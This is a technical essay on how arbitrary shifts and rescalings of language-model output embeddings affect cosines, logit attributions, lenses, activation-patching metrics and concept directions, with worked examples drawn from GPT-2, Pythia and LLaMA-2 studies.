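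Most language models train with Adam, which divides each step by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's past gradients. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) shows that, as a result, the correct token's step towards the current context vector no longer cancels the other tokens' steps away from it. Rare tokens have small gradients most of the time, so Adam enlarges their steps, and most of those steps point away from the context vector. In the extreme case, an optimizer uses only the sign of each gradient. In the example, it would raise each coordinate of u_a by one step and lower each coordinate of u_b and u_c by one, so each coordinate of the mean would fall by a third of a step.

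According to *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026), gradient descent with momentum, Shampoo and Muon keep the mean vector fixed, but Adam, Adafactor and Lion do not. Shampoo and Muon treat the weights as a matrix instead of scaling each entry separately. In a test with 512 classes and 300 training steps, the mean vector moved by less than 10⁻¹⁵ with the first group of optimizers and by 0.36 to 1.4 with the second.

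Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, pulls the mean towards zero. If the optimizer would otherwise keep the mean fixed, the mean shrinks geometrically. For example, at a rate of 0.00003 per step, about 5% of it remains after 100,000 steps. With Adam, the drift can counteract the decay, so the mean need not end up near zero.

Some models also use z-loss, a penalty on the squared logarithm of the softmax's denominator. A shift changes this logarithm, so z-loss helps to select a shift too, but not the one that centres the vectors. If the logarithm were zero in every context, each logit would equal its token's log-probability. The average logit would then be at most −log V, or −10.8 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, whereas centring makes it zero.

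Centring the vectors after every training step avoids the drift. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) propose this in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* and note that centring leaves the probabilities, the loss and the gradients unchanged. In exact arithmetic, it would make no difference to the rest of an untied network trained without weight decay. It matters on real hardware because large logits have larger rounding errors. Suppose one logit is 128.5 and ten others are 128. The first token should have probability 0.142, but if its logit is rounded to 128, it gets 0.091.

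They trained models of 16 to 221 million parameters at seven learning rates and measured how far the loss rose above its best value, averaged over the learning rates. For the largest model without weight tying, this average rise was 0.41 with no countermeasure, 0.11 with z-loss and 0.06 with centring. So the shift can affect whether training succeeds, even though it leaves the probabilities defined by the formula unchanged.

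Adam also changes the probabilities themselves. Kar analyses a simplified model with one bias per token and an Adam-like optimizer without momentum. If a token appears at regular intervals, its probability settles below its true frequency. It reaches 77% of that frequency if the interval equals the optimizer's memory, and 3% if the interval is ten times as long. Centring can't undo this, because it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

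### What narrows the choice of matrix

None of this determines A. As noted in the first section, a squared penalty on both sets of vectors does, up to a rotation or reflection. To see why, take one coordinate, and let P be the sum of its squares over all token vectors and Q the sum over all context vectors. If we stretch the tokens by t along this coordinate and shrink the contexts by t, the penalty becomes

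t²P + Q/t²,

which has a single minimum, at t⁴ = Q/P. There the two terms are equal, so the penalty balances the two sets of vectors. The same holds for a stretch along any other direction. Rotations change no lengths and stay free.

This explains why Steck and colleagues' second penalty gives unique cosines, but the explanation doesn't apply directly to language models. Weight decay can shrink a recommender system's user vectors directly because they are stored as parameters, but it affects a language model's context vectors only indirectly, through the weights of the many layers that compute them from the text. For this reason, Steck and colleagues expect cosines to be even harder to interpret in deep networks.

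Normalization before the output layer constrains A more tightly. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) requires a claim about a model to hold in every equivalent version that the model's architecture can realize. RMSNorm rules out most choices of A, but its learned weights still allow some. Doubling one of these weights and halving the same coordinate of every unembedding vector changes the cosines but not the output. RMSNorm can therefore realize the matrix diag(2, 0.5) from the first section.

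Moving the learned weights into the unembedding vectors, as in the recovery of the ellipsoid, leaves only rotations and reflections. If we then centre the adjusted vectors, two RMSNorm transformers with identical probabilities have identical cosines between them, provided that their context vectors point in enough different directions. (LayerNorm also removes the part of the context vector along (1, 1, …, 1), so we must remove the same part from the adjusted vectors.) This is the best case for the cosine between "dog" and "cat", and it requires moving the weights and centring, which someone who reads the raw matrix would skip.

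Fixing the lengths of the unembedding vectors instead doesn't always make their cosines identifiable. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies to Steck and colleagues that the ambiguity disappears if training forces the item vectors to have length 1, as some image and sentence models do. Normalizing afterwards doesn't help, because the arbitrary rescaling has already distorted the directions. But some rescalings keep every vector at length 1. For example, stretching horizontally and squeezing vertically can move four vectors from (±0.71, ±0.71) to (±0.87, ±0.5), which changes the cosine between the two on the right from 0 to 0.5.

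Rescaling single coordinates can preserve every vector's length and still change the angles only if the vectors are specially arranged. In a language model, many general matrices A do this without any special arrangement. Preserving the lengths of V token vectors imposes V equations on the matrix AᵀA, which has d(d + 1)/2 independent entries. With 50,000 tokens in 1,000 dimensions, that is 50,000 equations for 500,500 unknowns. This is also a problem for Finlayson and colleagues' proposal to recover unembedding vectors up to a rotation by assuming they have equal lengths. Assuming instead that context vectors lie on a sphere works better, because each context adds an equation and the supply of contexts is practically unlimited.

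Many models use the same vectors for input and output, which is called weight tying. Shifting these vectors also changes the network's inputs, so it can change the predictions. The same is true of multiplying them by a general invertible matrix A. A transformer's running sum carries the input vectors up to the output layer, so its coordinates would have to change by A to match the new inputs and by A⁻ᵀ to keep the logits the same. Only rotations and reflections satisfy both requirements.

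Tying removes ambiguity, but the shared vectors then have to both represent input tokens and predict output tokens. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) reports that tied vectors resemble the output vectors of untied models more than the input vectors, and proposes that this happens because the output layer's gradients dominate early in training. Cosines between tied vectors therefore probably reflect mostly, but not only, the vectors' role in predicting tokens.

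### Cosines across training runs

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk provide some of the most relevant evidence on whether training determines the angles in practice, although they set out to improve training. They compared Adam with Coupled Adam, their variant that scales the steps of all tokens equally and so stops most of the drift. For each model, they correlated the cosines between word vectors with human similarity ratings and averaged the results over four benchmarks. They also correlated the vectors' lengths with token frequency.

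| Parameters, training tokens | Optimizer | Test loss | Length of mean ÷ average length | Cosines and human ratings | Lengths and frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M, 5B | Adam | 3.14 | 0.67 | 0.15 | −0.54 |
| 125M, 5B | Coupled Adam | 3.12 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| 125M, 20B | Adam | 3.03 | 0.82 | 0.05 | −0.66 |
| 125M, 20B | Coupled Adam | 2.97 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| 760M, 5B | Adam | 2.85 | 0.63 | 0.14 | −0.49 |
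| 760M, 5B | Coupled Adam | 2.86 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| 1.3B, 105B | Adam | 2.278 | 0.43 | 0.52 | −0.52 |
| 1.3B, 105B | Coupled Adam | 2.277 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

Models with almost the same loss can have very different cosines. The two 760-million-parameter models differ by only 0.01 in loss, but the cosines of one match human judgements much more closely than those of the other. Vector lengths are even less consistent, since common tokens have short vectors in the Adam models and long ones in the Coupled Adam models.

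More training doesn't help either. As the 125-million-parameter model went from 5 to 20 billion tokens under Adam, its loss improved, but the agreement between its cosines and human ratings fell from 0.15 to 0.05. By then, the mean vector's length had grown to 82% of the average vector length. If the vectors had equal lengths, the average cosine over all pairs of tokens would be 0.82², or about 0.67, so we could learn little about either word from a high cosine between "dog" and "cat". The shift may not explain the whole gap, though, because the two optimizers also treat rare tokens differently.

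The results look much more stable when the optimizer is held fixed. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained the 1.3-billion-parameter models only once, but they trained each smaller model three times from different random starting points, and its agreement with human ratings typically varied by only a few hundredths. Nelson and colleagues' comparison of two runs of Pythia-160M also suggests stability, because allowing the matrix to change the angles hardly improved the match between their context vectors. But these results are averages over many words or contexts, so the cosine of one particular pair could still vary a good deal from run to run.

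Yao and colleagues accept the objection that training returns one specific set of parameters, and the geometry of those parameters is a fact about the trained model. But a property that varies between equivalent parameter settings is a property of the parameters and the training procedure, not of the function the model computes. A stronger claim requires showing that the property is stable across random seeds and training runs.

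This seems right to me as a standard of evidence, and it is not hard to apply to "dog" and "cat".

To test a claim about the cosine, one would train the model several times, adjust and centre the vectors each time, and report how much the cosine varies. A claim about probabilities doesn't need this test, because the log-odds of "dog" against "cat" in a given text are the same in every equivalent version of the model.

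## Logit differences in the analysis of GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), one of the best-known attempts to explain how a language model reaches an answer, studies how GPT-2 small continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong answer is "John", the subject. The paper's main measure is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". This difference is the log-odds of "Mary" against "John", so it is the same in every equivalent version of the model.

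The 100,000 test sentences came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. The logit difference averaged 3.56, which makes the right name typically about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences, but its average probability was only 49%. Most of the remaining probability must have gone to tokens other than the two names, which don't affect the logit difference. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model and task. Accuracy normally requires the right name to have a higher logit than every other token, not just the wrong name, which probably explains most of the gap between 79.7% and 99.3%.

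The measures also came apart when Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentions one of the names again.

| Added sentence | Mean logit difference | Mean probability of the right name | Wrong name ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Mentions John again | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Mentions Mary again | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

Another mention of Mary cuts the typical odds about tenfold but lowers her probability by only about a quarter. Mentioning John again raises Mary's probability by ten points, even though it hardly changes the odds.

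Wang and colleagues tested which attention heads produce the difference. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and GPT-2 small has 12 in each of its 12 layers. For each head, they replaced what it sends to the output with what it would send if the sentence contained three unrelated names, and measured the change in the logit difference. Replacing heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, counting from zero) lowered the difference a lot. These "name movers" attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it. Replacing heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the difference, so these two normally lower it, which favors the wrong answer.

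They then traced the name movers' inputs back through the network and identified a circuit of 26 heads. With all the other heads fixed at their average outputs, the circuit still produced a logit difference of about 3.10, or 87% of the original.

### Direct logit attribution

A simpler calculation, direct logit attribution, divides the log-odds among the components without changing any of them. It uses the transformer's running sum, to which every attention head and feed-forward block adds its output. Just before the final normalization, this sum equals c₁ + c₂ + … + c_n, with one vector for each component (the initial token and position vectors also count as components).

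LayerNorm then centres this sum, divides it by the standard deviation σ of its coordinates, and applies learned weights and biases. As before, we can move everything except the division into the unembedding vectors and a bias for each token. If u_Mary and u_John are the adjusted vectors and δ = u_Mary − u_John, then

log-odds = (c₁·δ + c₂·δ + … + c_n·δ) / σ + b,

where b is the difference between the two tokens' biases. To attribute a prediction, we run the model once, save every component's output and the value of σ, and compute c_i·δ / σ for each component. That number is the component's share of the log-odds, and the shares and b add up to the total exactly.

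Adding the same vector to every unembedding vector doesn't change δ, so it doesn't change any head's share of the log-odds. Rotating the running sum and the unembedding vectors together doesn't change the shares either. But the output probabilities determine only the total log-odds. Another network could have the same probabilities and divide the log-odds among its heads quite differently, so a share describes how one particular network works.

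A head's share of a single logit, c_i·u_Mary / σ, is less reliable than its share of a logit difference because it can change when the same vector is added to every unembedding vector. Suppose the running example's vectors belong to "John" at (1, 0), "Mary" at (0, 1) and "the" at (−1, −1), and the context vector (1, 2) is the sum of three heads' outputs. For simplicity, let σ be 1 and omit the biases. The table gives each head's share of Mary's logit before and after adding (1, −3) to every unembedding vector, followed by its share of the logit difference.

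| Head | Output | Mary's logit | Mary's logit, shifted | Mary minus John, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies "Mary" | (0, 2) | 2 | −4 | 2 |
| Favours any name | (2, 2) | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Opposes "Mary" | (−1, −2) | −2 | 3 | −1 |
| Total | (1, 2) | 2 | −3 | 1 |

The shift reverses the sign of every contribution to the "Mary" logit. Someone using the shifted vectors might conclude that the copying head suppresses "Mary" and the opposing head promotes it.

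(GPT-2 ties its input and output vectors, so we would have to give the output layer its own copy before shifting it.)

### John, the average token and the probability-weighted average

A score for "Mary" needs a reference vector that shifts with the unembedding vectors. This can be John's vector or the mean of all the unembedding vectors. Subtracting the mean centres the vectors. The centred score, c_i·(u_Mary − ū) / σ, is the head's contribution to Mary's log-odds against each token, averaged over the vocabulary. The *HookedTransformer* documentation for TransformerLens, a software library for this kind of analysis, recommends centring because components that add the same amount to every logit are then less likely to mislead people.

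We can also ask about the log-probability of "Mary". It doesn't split into exact shares, because the denominator of the softmax depends on all the components together. For a small change in the context vector, though, the effect is the dot product of that change with

u_Mary − Σ_k p_k u_k.

This compares "Mary" with a mean that weights each token by its current probability. In the example, the weighted mean is (0.26, 0.72).

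| Head | Against John | Against the vocabulary mean | Against the weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies "Mary" | 2 | 2 | 0.55 |
| Favours any name | 0 | 2 | 0.03 |
| Opposes "Mary" | −1 | −2 | −0.29 |

All three columns are unchanged by a shift, but they measure different things. The head that favours any name raises Mary and John equally, so its share of the logit difference is 0, although it does raise both names relative to the average token. Its contribution relative to the weighted mean is close to 0, because the two names already have nearly all the probability and a little more of this head's output would hardly increase it.

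Removing the head altogether changes the context vector to (−1, 0). The probability of "Mary" falls from 0.73 to 0.24, and "the" becomes the most likely token at 0.67, but the log-odds of "Mary" against "John" stay at 1. A circuit that explains the logit difference may therefore not explain why the model predicts a name at all.

The unweighted mean over a real vocabulary gives a fragment of computer code the same weight as "John", so a head can get a high score just by raising the logits of English words in general.

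### The logit lens and lists of promoted tokens

The logit lens applies the final normalization and the unembedding vectors to the running sum at an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. The post's plots show GPT-2's top prediction for the next token at each layer, which often gets close to the final prediction long before the last layer.

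The post colours each of these guesses by its logit, and also shows the rank of the final answer at every layer and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each layer's distribution and the final one. A shift changes the colours but not the ranks or the divergence. It adds the same number to every logit at a given layer, but that number can differ between layers, so a logit that rises steadily across layers before the shift might fall after it.

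Researchers make similar lists for single heads and neurons. They take the dot product of a component's output with every unembedding vector and call the highest-scoring tokens "promoted". Shifting all the unembedding vectors by the same vector preserves the order of the tokens and the gaps between their scores, but it can change the sign of a score. In the example, the copying head gives "Mary", "John" and "the" scores of 2, 0 and −2 with the original vectors, and −4, −6 and −8 with the shifted ones.

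Whether a component raises a token's probability also depends on the context. If the component adds a score g_y to the logit of each token y, the probability of y rises exactly when exp(g_y) exceeds the average of exp(g_k) over all tokens, weighted by their probabilities without the component. The token with the highest score therefore always becomes more probable and the one with the lowest score less probable, unless all the scores are equal. The probability of a token with a score in between can rise or fall. Adding the copying head's output raises the probability of "Mary" from 0.24 to 0.73 and lowers that of "John" from 0.67 to 0.27, although John's original score is exactly 0.

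Wang and colleagues used both kinds of evidence for the name movers. They plotted each head's attention to a name against the dot product of its output with that name's vector, and found correlations above 0.81. A shift adds a different amount to that dot product in each sentence, so it can change the correlation unless the vectors are centred first. They also simulated a head attending only to one name and checked whether that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens, a test that a shift doesn't affect because it leaves the ranking of tokens unchanged. The name was in the top five for over 95% of names with the name movers, compared with under 20% for an average head.

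The lens also depends on the earlier layers using the same coordinates as the last one. *interpreting GPT* notes that a model could do the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate its vectors at every layer, which would make the lens useless. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for the models BLOOM and GPT Neo. The tuned lens decodes each layer's vectors after applying a map trained to reproduce the model's final distribution as closely as possible.

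### Choosing a metric

The choice of metric matters even more in activation patching, which copies a component's activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another to see how the output changes. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that changing the metric or the method of altering the prompt could change which components appear to matter.

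Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend computing several metrics, since these take little compute compared with running the model. They trust the logit difference most when the metrics disagree. A component can easily add a fixed amount to the logit difference, whatever the other components have contributed, but its effect on a probability depends heavily on the starting probability. For example, adding 2 to the log-odds of a token against all the others raises its probability from 0.001 to 0.007, or from 0.27 to 0.73.

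Log-probability avoids part of this problem but stops rising once the right answer is the top guess. This happens because the weighted mean approaches the vector for "Mary" as the probability of "Mary" approaches 1, so the difference between them shrinks to zero. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with GPT-2 medium and the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The log-probability of the answer levels off after layer 17, and its probability jumps at around the same layer. The answer's rank changes abruptly around layer 15 and doesn't reflect any of the other changes.

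Rank and accuracy can miss a component that contributes a lot without pushing the answer past a threshold, or attribute the whole effect to whichever component pushes it past. They are better for checking a finished circuit than for finding its parts. Heimersheim and Nanda call the raw logit "somewhat unprincipled" because its baseline is arbitrary, though they say it tends to work in practice and that centring helps. For questions about the whole output, they suggest the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

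The logit difference can also give false positives. Suppose the model prefers "John" on some prompt, with log-odds of −4 for "Mary", and a patch damages the model so that all its log-odds halve. The log-odds for "Mary" rise to −2, which looks like progress towards the right answer even though the patch carried no information about "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda advise also checking the logits or log-probabilities of the individual answers.

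### Shares and the effects of removal

A component's share of the log-odds isn't enough to predict what would happen without it. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. They found eight of these backup heads. Attribution on a normal run can't detect this compensation, since it leaves every component in place.

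Direct attribution also misses components that act through others. The circuit's "S-inhibition" heads affect the answer by making the name movers attend less to "John", which changes what those later heads copy. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes GPT-5's description of the circuit, in which the S-inhibition heads "actively suppress its logit at the final position". That describes a direct effect on the output, but Wang and colleagues found these heads by changing what the heads send to the name movers.

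The 87% score has limits too. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found gaps of up to 3.09 in the logit difference. The circuit can therefore match the model well when intact but poorly when some of its heads are removed. The score also uses only the logit difference, so it doesn't measure errors in how the circuit treats the rest of the vocabulary.

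### Neurons that act through the normalization scale

Direct attribution holds σ fixed, but every component affects σ. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their dot products with name vectors are not properly scaled for this reason, though they got similar correlations when they tried to correct for it. Some neurons act mainly through their effect on σ.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied "entropy neurons" in the last layer of several models. These neurons have large output weights but add almost the same amount to every logit. Stolfo and colleagues centred GPT-2 small's unembedding vectors and found that they barely extend in about a dozen of the 768 directions. The entropy neurons write almost entirely into those directions. (This is meaningful only because normalization, with its learned weights moved into the unembedding vectors,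 rules out stretching.)

An output in such a direction has a dot product close to zero with every difference vector, so direct attribution gives it almost no share of any log-odds. But it lengthens the running sum, which raises σ and shrinks all the log-odds by the same factor. In the three-token example, doubling σ halves the logits and lowers the probability of "Mary" from 0.73 to 0.59, though "Mary" remains the most likely token. In a real model the biases don't shrink, so the order of closely matched tokens can change.

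To measure how much of a neuron's effect goes through σ, Stolfo and colleagues fixed the neuron's activation at its average and recorded the change in loss, once letting σ respond and once holding σ constant. The two results hardly differed for randomly chosen neurons. For entropy neurons, about 80% of the effect went through σ in GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% did in Pythia and Gemma.

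Stolfo and colleagues fed GPT-2 small 100 tokens of text followed by the same 100 tokens again, which makes the second half easy to predict. They held one entropy neuron at its average activation from the first half. The entropy of the predictions, a measure of the model's uncertainty, fell by up to 70%. The neuron normally keeps the model from becoming too confident, which raises the loss slightly when the top guess is right and lowers it a lot when the guess is wrong.

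They also found neurons that raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. If "Mary" and "John" are about equally common, such a neuron hardly affects their logit difference. Comparing either name's logit with the mean logit over the vocabulary would reveal the neuron's effect, because the average token in a large vocabulary is much rarer than either name.

### What recent methods report

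Researchers still use the logit difference in patching experiments. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) defines the effect of a patch as the change in the logit difference between the correct and incorrect answers. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains patching to non-experts, says that researchers usually plot the patched run's output against the layer of the patch. The plot's shape depends on the metric, as the example from GPT-2 medium shows.

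Lenses need a different measure because nobody knows in advance which two tokens to compare. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and tested it mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer, they computed how a small change in the running sum affects the final running sum at the current and later positions, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts. The lens applies the resulting matrix J to an activation before the usual normalization and unembedding. If J is the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens.

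They report mostly ranked lists of tokens. In one example, they told the model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence. The top tokens included "nine" at intermediate layers and "seven" at later ones, although the model wrote neither. They also compared three lenses on six sets of prompts that require a known intermediate step, by counting how often the word for that step appeared among the top k tokens at any layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets, and the tuned lens did worst overall. The order was reversed when they measured how well each lens predicted the model's next token. None of these measures changes under a shift, so the reversal reflects a real difference between finding intermediate steps and predicting the output.

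Other measurements in the same paper are less secure. The Jacobian lens assigns each token y a vector v_y, which equals Jᵀu_y if we ignore the normalization weights. Adding s to every unembedding vector therefore adds Jᵀs to every v_y. Unless one centres the vectors or fixes the shift in some other way, this has the following effects.

| Measure | Does a common shift change it? |
|---|---|
| Ranked tokens, and how often a word is in the top k | No |
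| Divergence from the model's final output, agreement on the top token | No |
| Dot product or cosine of an activation with one token's vector | Yes |
| Fraction of an activation that a few token vectors can explain | Yes |
| Swapping two tokens' vectors within an activation | The size of the change, but not its direction |

Gurnee and colleagues approximate an activation with a sum of a few token vectors, using only non-negative coefficients. They report that this sum accounts for at most 10% of the variance in activations, yet has a large influence on what the model can report about itself. The 10% figure is central to the paper's argument, but it would change if a long enough vector were added to every token vector. All the token vectors would then point in nearly the same direction, while the model's outputs would stay the same.

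The shift affects the swap less. The swap exchanges an activation's coordinates along v_a and v_b, which moves the activation by a multiple of v_a − v_b. The shift is common to both vectors, so it cancels in that difference, though it can still change the multiple. Gurnee and colleagues also describe a variant, the template lens, which builds its vectors from the model's activations just before a given word would appear and subtracts the average over other words. This makes its reference point explicit.

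Even a lens's ranked list can favor common words at any layer, whatever the activation contains. This is because the final step adds a bias to every token's score, and the bias tends to be higher for common tokens. *J Lens a Failed Replication on GPT-2*, a 2026 forum post that gives the rank of the correct answer at each layer, reports a correlation of 0.656 between this bias and the logarithm of the token's frequency. Lists for single components avoid the problem when they use only the component's own dot products, without the bias.

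## Concept directions from word pairs in LLaMA-2

In 2013, researchers noticed that the difference between the word vectors for "man" and "woman" is roughly parallel to the difference between those for "king" and "queen". The usual test of such an analogy takes the vector for "king", subtracts "man", adds "woman", and checks which word's vector has the highest cosine with the result. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that accuracy with GloVe vectors was reportedly 75% in earlier tests but under 30% on a larger collection of analogies called BATS. The pattern therefore holds only for some relations, so any claim about it has to specify which word pairs it covers.

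In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) turned the observation into a theory of the softmax output layer and tested it on LLaMA-2 7B, an open model from Meta. They distinguish three things people mean when they say a model represents a concept as a direction: the word differences for the concept are all parallel, a linear probe can measure the concept, or adding a vector to h(x) changes the concept. They prove that the three meanings can be unified by a suitable definition of the angle between vectors.

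### Concepts as pairs of words

Park and colleagues define a concept as a factor that can change in isolation, as when a model's output switches from French to English without changing its meaning. Each concept has two values in a fixed order, such as male to female, and the concept's value can be read from the output word. A concept then amounts to a collection of word pairs that differ only in that factor, such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen". The researchers call these counterfactual pairs, because the second word is what the model would have produced if the concept's value alone had been different.

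Two concepts are causally separable if a word exists for every combination of their values. Male to female and English to French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English to French and English to Russian are not, because no word is both French and Russian.

A vector w is the direction of a concept if the difference vector of every counterfactual pair is a positive multiple of w. For "king" and "queen", with α as the multiple,

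log [ p(queen | x) / p(king | x) ] = h(x)·(u_queen − u_king) = α h(x)·w.

By the measurement theorem, the log-odds within each pair are linear in h(x), with the same direction for every pair. Only α differs between "king"/"queen" and "roi"/"reine". Exactly parallel differences require the pairs' log-odds to be proportional in every context, and real word pairs meet this condition only approximately.

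The direction w works as a linear probe without any training. A trained probe learns from labelled texts, so it also picks up features that happen to correlate with the label. If French texts were disproportionately about men, a trained probe for French could use signs of maleness, whereas a direction built from "king" and "roi" would not. Park and colleagues therefore suggest that w might be seen as an ideal probe.

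That holds only for questions about what the model will output. Lee and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't cover ordinary probing, in which both the direction and a threshold come from labelled examples. By construction, w cannot detect information in h(x) that has no effect on the next token, such as the text length in an earlier example, but a trained probe can. A trained probe also works for concepts that no word pair expresses.

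### An inner product that separates concepts

We need an inner product, which defines lengths and angles, to tell whether gender and language have independent directions or to remove one of them from a vector. Every inner product has the form wᵀMz for some symmetric matrix M that gives every non-zero vector a positive length. For the Euclidean inner product, M is the identity.

Park and colleagues argue that training does not pick out any particular M, because its objective depends only on the probabilities. Applying a matrix A leaves those alone but changes the angles that a fixed M gives. (LLaMA-2 normalizes its context vectors, which rules out many choices of A, but the objective itself has no preference.)

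They therefore add a principle of their own, that causally separable concepts should be orthogonal. An inner product with this property is a causal inner product. It also turns the direction w, which measures a concept, into a steering vector, which changes it. Add a multiple t of Mw to the context vector. For any separable concept with direction z,

(h(x) + tMw)·z = h(x)·z + t wᵀMz = h(x)·z,

so the log-odds within z's pairs stay the same. The same calculation with w in place of z adds t wᵀMw, which is positive when t is, so the log-odds within w's own pairs rise.

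Finding M directly would require the directions of many concepts, so Park and colleagues use the vocabulary instead. If we learn that a random token is French, we learn little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Formally, they assume that (Mw)·u_y and (Mz)·u_y are independent when y is a token drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, although the proof only needs them to be uncorrelated.

The proof also supposes that there are d mutually separable concepts whose directions form a basis. Scale these directions to length 1 under M and make them the columns of a matrix G. They are orthogonal under M, so GᵀMG is the identity, which gives M⁻¹ = GGᵀ. Let K be the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. By the assumption about random tokens, the d quantities in GᵀMu_y are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, so their covariance matrix GᵀMKMG is diagonal. Call it D⁻¹. Since MG is the inverse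 transpose of G, this rearranges to

K = G D⁻¹ Gᵀ.

Nothing determines the d entries of D. Park and colleagues set them all to 1, which makes K equal to GGᵀ and M equal to K⁻¹. The estimated causal inner product of w and z is then

wᵀK⁻¹z.

Suppose a model has two dimensions and a vocabulary of four words, with "king" at (−3, −1), "queen" at (1, −1), "roi" at (−1, 1) and "reine" at (3, 1). The direction from male to female is w = (4, 0) and the direction from English to French is z = (2, 2). Their Euclidean cosine is 0.71. The covariance matrix K of the four word vectors has rows (5, 1) and (1, 1), so K⁻¹w is (1, −1). The dot product of K⁻¹w and z is 0, so the two concepts are orthogonal under the causal inner product.

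The next table starts from a context in which "king" is the most likely word and compares two ways of making "queen" equally likely.

| Context vector | Logits of king, queen, roi, reine | Queen against king | Roi against king |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, (−1, 0) | 3, −1, 1, −3 | −4 | −2 |
| After adding K⁻¹w = (1, −1) | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0 | −2 |
| After adding w/4 = (1, 0) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

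Both additions raise the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by 4. Adding a multiple of w itself also makes French more likely, because w and z are not orthogonal under the ordinary dot product.

### Why the estimate survives both invariances

Suppose we replace every u_y by A u_y + s. The shift drops out of the difference vectors and out of the covariance matrix, which subtracts the mean. The matrix turns w into Aw, z into Az and K into AKAᵀ. Substituting these into the causal inner product gives

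(Aw)ᵀ(AKAᵀ)⁻¹(Az) = wᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀK⁻¹A⁻¹Az = wᵀK⁻¹z.

The Euclidean inner product instead becomes wᵀAᵀAz, which generally differs from wᵀz. In the four-word model, halving the first coordinate of every unembedding vector and doubling the first coordinate of every context vector lowers the Euclidean cosine from 0.71 to 0.45, while the causal cosine stays at 0.

The steering vector K⁻¹w becomes (AKAᵀ)⁻¹Aw = A⁻ᵀK⁻¹w, so it changes the same way context vectors do. Two people with equivalent versions of a model would compute different numbers for w and K⁻¹w but would agree on every angle between concepts and on the effect of every intervention. The angles and effects also stay the same if they first move LLaMA-2's normalization weights into the unembedding vectors.

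But other inner products are also invariant under both changes. We could weight each token by its frequency when computing the covariance, or average the product of the two concepts' log-odds over a set of texts. Each option gives the same angles in every equivalent version of the model, but different options generally give different angles. So although invariance rules out the Euclidean product as a fact about the model's behaviour, it isn't enough to justify replacing it with K⁻¹.

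### What the choice of K⁻¹ costs

K gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, however rare it is. Park and colleagues defend this choice because running text contains accidental correlations between separable concepts, such as when French texts are mostly about men. Some evidence from older word vectors favors weighting by frequency instead. In *Zipfian Whitening*, Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024) whitened such vectors, transforming them so that their coordinates were uncorrelated and had equal variance, and scored them on a standard test of sentence similarity. For GloVe, whitening raised the score from 46.2 to 52.2 with uniform weights and to 66.9 with word frequencies as weights. For word2vec, uniform whitening lowered the score from 57.0 to 56.0, while frequency-weighted whitening raised it to 66.5.

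This tests sentence similarity, not whether separable concepts are orthogonal. Yokoi and colleagues also say that uniform weights tend to work for the internal representations of language models, where each vector belongs to one occurrence of a word. But an unembedding matrix has one vector per token, however often the token occurs, so their argument for frequency weights seems to apply to it.

Whether two concepts are orthogonal can depend on the weights. If "king" had 70% of the weight in the four-word model and the other three words had 10% each, the causal cosine between gender and language would be −0.38 instead of 0. The assumption about random tokens matters because a vocabulary in which most of the French nouns were masculine would also make the cosine nonzero, even with uniform weights.

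The proof assumes a full basis of mutually separable concepts, which for LLaMA-2 means 4,096 concepts. Nobody has a list of concepts that form such a basis, so nobody can check whether a causal inner product exists for the model.

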